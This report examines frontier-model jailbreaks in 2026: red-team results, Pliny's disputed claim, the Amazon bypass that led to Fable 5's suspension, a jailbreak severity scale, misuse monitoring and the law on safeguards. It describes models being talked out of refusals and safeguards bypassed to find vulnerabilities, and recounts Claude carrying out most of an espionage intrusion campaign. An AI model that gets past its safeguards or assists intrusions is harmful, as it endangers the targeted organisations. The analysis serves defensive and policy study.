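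According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, and expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks after OpenAI had dealt with the first ones.

Anthropic's results for Fable 5, released in June 2026, were more favourable. The Institute, bug-bounty participants, other outside testers and Anthropic's own staff all attacked its hacking safeguards, and Anthropic concluded that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". When the classifiers detect a hacking request, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. Mythos 5, which lacks those classifiers, scored far higher on tests of the skills needed to exploit software flaws. Its scores indicate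 how much ability the safeguards withhold, but do not measure how well the safeguards resist attack.

Soon after the launch, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced that they had "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what they said were the model's internal instructions. Anthropic denied that its safety systems had been jailbroken. It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. It also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain something dangerous.

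Much of this dispute is about the word "jailbreak". Anthropic reserves it for attacks that defeat the separate classifiers and give real help with something like a bioweapon. It acknowledged that people can talk the model out of its own refusals, and said this is a familiar limitation of nearly all language models. That is already a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, and Pliny may well have managed it. But it would show only that the weakest layer failed, which earlier tests had already established. To show that the classifiers failed too, Pliny would need answers on a blocked subject that came from Fable 5 itself and told an attacker something they could not easily find elsewhere. Anthropic says none of the screenshots meet that standard. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but it also has the logs.

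### What a failed search proves

A long search that finds no universal jailbreak is good news for a developer, and it is possible to say roughly how good. Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of r per hour, and that every hour of testing is independent of the others. The chance that they find none in T hours is

e^(−rT)

This chance falls to 5% when rT is about 3. If testers find nothing in 1,000 hours, the data rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above 3 jailbreaks per 1,000 hours. The true rate may be zero, but it may also be one jailbreak every 333 hours, which is about eight weeks of full-time work for one person or less than a week for a team of ten.

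Red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on the final version of Anthropic's 2026 classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. The upper limit on the rate of finding one is therefore 3 divided by 1,736, or about 1.7 per 1,000 hours, which would be respectable for a safeguard that adds so little computation.

Both assumptions behind the formula are doubtful. Hours of testing are not independent, because people repeat each other's ideas. If twenty people spend their first day trying the same public attacks, they have done little more than one person's work, and the real limit is higher than the formula gives. The rate can also rise over time as people learn. Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 would have given a null result if the company had stopped it after five days instead of seven.

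The formula also assumes that attackers resemble the testers. An expert who needs seven hours to find a universal jailbreak finds them at a rate of about 143 per 1,000 hours, nearly 50 times the upper limit the formula gives after 1,000 hours without one. If most participants in a bounty programme are less skilled than that, they could easily find nothing in a system that the expert would break in a day. Something like this happened with the two-stage version of Anthropic's classifiers, which outside experts broke and bounty hunters did not. The formula can also overestimate attackers' success rate when the testers have inside information and the attackers are ordinary criminals. A developer who reports only the number of hours therefore omits who did the testing, which is more important.

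## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the lessons drawn for deployment and law

In June 2026, a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 from all users for nearly three weeks. Testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. People disagreed about how much the new jailbreak mattered, but hardly anyone disputed what it had got the model to do.

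### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected.

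On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that it remained unclear why Amazon had tested the model or when it first contacted Anthropic.

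Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter placing both under export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick notified Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. The controls barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

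Anthropic, the government and Amazon spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence. On June 26 the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on July 1. That day, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", the Miami Herald reported.

### How serious was the bypass?

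The letter did not explain the threat, so most of what the public knows of the government's case comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Axios. They said Amazon had reached parts of Mythos that endangered national security. One official said the administration did not see other models as similar threats, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration, to ensure that the government's security apparatus was "hardened enough". A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

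Part of this is reasonable. Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking environments. An official who hears that someone has bypassed the safeguards on such a model cannot immediately know whether the bypass yields only minor bugs.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* argued that the jailbreak technique had a limited effect. The company had seen it find a few simple, already known vulnerabilities, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. It added that probably no provider could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

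By June 30 Anthropic had tested the comparison and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had not mentioned this in its first statement. All eight other models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

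Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She thought the behaviour was ordinary defensive code review. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so anything that helps a programmer patch software could also show an attacker where the software is weak. In her view, the bypass "cannot meaningfully be fixed", and trying would only make the model less useful to defenders. About 100 cybersecurity professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to rescind the controls.

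Anthropic had an obvious stake in the result of its own comparison, but the letter, whose signatories included people at competitors such as Google, said much the same about other models. The letter also said that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, whereas Anthropic says that Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model. If Anthropic is right, the government had good reason to worry about the underlying model. Even so, Amazon's report was poor evidence that anyone had reached that model's most dangerous abilities.

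The government and the company settled on a technical fix. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and said that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, not adaptive attacks on the classifier. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris was wrong that nobody could block the behaviour, but right that blocking it would affect legitimate users.

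According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reports their view accurately, it supports the decision to restore Fable 5 more than the decision to withdraw it.

### A scale for jailbreaks

There was no agreed way to measure how severe a jailbreak was. In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale rates each jailbreak on four axes.

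| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | It gives expert-level output or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
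| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, and ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that gives real help to an expert hacker but takes great patience to reproduce would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

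The four scores add up to a provisional level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. At five times per level, for example, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one. Assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to stop the jailbreak.

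A jailbreak with no capability gain is at level 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software, disclosed in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. If a jailbreak led a model to produce the same output today, the jailbreak would be at level 0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

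If Anthropic described the Amazon report accurately, that jailbreak would also be at or near level 0. The government might well have disagreed, but both sides would at least have known to test first whether weaker models could do the same.

Measuring against existing tools has a drawback, because those tools include other companies' AI models. Suppose three developers release models that can all write a new kind of attack once jailbroken. The first release gives attackers a new capability, but by the third, the same jailbreak may score 0, even though attackers are much better off than they were before the first. The scale therefore helps developers decide which jailbreak to fix today, but it is a poor measure of how much danger the industry has added over a year.

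Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used to rate software flaws for two decades. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), listed its six members to Congress as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of them had worked on the July draft, so the Forum's version is probably based on it. The Forum's version remains a proposal, and no government has bound itself to use it.

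### Releasing a model whose safeguards may fail

If some jailbreaks will always get through, a developer has to decide who gets a model, how to detect misuse and how to respond to it. Vetting users can help where a classifier cannot, because breaking into a network may be a crime or a paid security test. The difference depends on who does it and whether the owner has agreed, and a prompt is poor evidence of either. Anthropic therefore presents Fable 5's block on penetration testing as a stopgap until it has better ways to give access only to people it trusts. Meanwhile, the vetted partners use Mythos 5. This arrangement leaves out many honest defenders and depends on the partners keeping their accounts secure.

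Monitoring depends on keeping records. Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and admits that this is a real drawback for customers. A company that handles medical or legal records, for example, might prefer a provider that keeps no data.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another use of the model itself, in which Claude briefly assesses after each answer whether the conversation was harmful and how urgently a person should look at it. On Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

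At that rate, nearly all flags would be wrong if harmful conversations were rare. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, then out of a million conversations the method would flag 78 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, so staff would need the priority scores to decide what to read. The 78% figure also doesn't account for harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed, and a user who has fooled the model into answering may also have fooled it into assessing the conversation favourably.

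Still, Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Recent attacks show why such detection is needed. In late 2025 Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude to attempt intrusions into about thirty organisations. Claude carried out most of the operation. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting similar campaigns by criminals and hacktivists.

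Outsiders can also find jailbreaks, but this helps only if the developer listens to them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report one. He leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release. Even with those connections, he finds that companies dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and do not promise to act. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a reporting programme for hacking jailbreaks on HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform, and began setting up a team to watch submissions around the clock. These changes should help independent researchers more than Amazon, which could already reach the White House by phone.

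Early government testing is a less obvious remedy, because the US government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Anthropic has since promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help its testers, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. This might make officials less likely to be surprised, but they and developers would still need to agree beforehand on which findings justify a delay or a recall. Before the suspension, companies largely made that judgement themselves. A February 2026 Frontier Model Forum report describes firms deciding for themselves which safeguards are sufficient against hacking, while weighing the benefits to defenders.

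None of these measures works well once a developer has released a model's weights. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 within about five hours of the letter and had a new classifier running in under three weeks, but a developer can't do either for downloaded copies. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at least 98% of the time, so those safeguards may add little. A cautious developer would test what a model can do without its safeguards before releasing the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

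### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring robust safeguards. Under Article 55 of its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must conduct and document adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate "systemic risks", such as large-scale harm to public health or safety. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the Code lists jailbreaking as an example of such pressure. It also lists measures a developer might use, including staged access and initially withholding a model's weights.

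"Sufficiently" makes this a duty to have adequate safeguards. A jailbreak is a breach only if the remaining risk is unacceptable given how the developer releases the model. The Code does not specify how many hours of expert attack a safeguard should withstand, but a regulator could compare a developer's safeguards with those of its competitors. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) proposes a minimum standard consisting only of defences that leading developers already use. In FAR.AI's July tests, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while attackers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. A developer whose model can be broken for so little money would find it hard to argue that nothing better was feasible.

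American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state sets no minimum level of robustness, but it can fine a company that promises a particular safeguard and doesn't provide it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks. A similar Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026).

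A company's duty to follow its own framework is only as strict as the framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules on who decides. If a framework doesn't specify how hard the safeguards should be to break, a jailbreak can hardly prove that the company violated it.

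California's reporting duty would probably not have covered the Amazon finding either. Developers must report incidents that include harm from a catastrophic risk and certain losses of control, but not a jailbreak that has hurt nobody. The state's measure of risk also differs from Anthropic's scale. It excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form, but only from a source other than an AI foundation model, so a developer could not qualify for the exclusion just by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answer.

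The federal executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a clearinghouse through which agencies handle cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Anthropic has agreed to take part, and says the wider security and evaluation standard it wants to develop with the government would be voluntary. On that account, the order supports information sharing and encourages testing but does not require a fixed level of jailbreak resistance.

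Ten days later, the government used export controls to get Fable 5 withdrawn. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology and do not define an adequate safeguard. In effect, though, the government applied a stricter standard than any of these laws, because one narrow bypass was enough to remove a model from the market. Anthropic objected that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to set out a transparent process. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that, for now, the United States has "a de-facto licensing regime".
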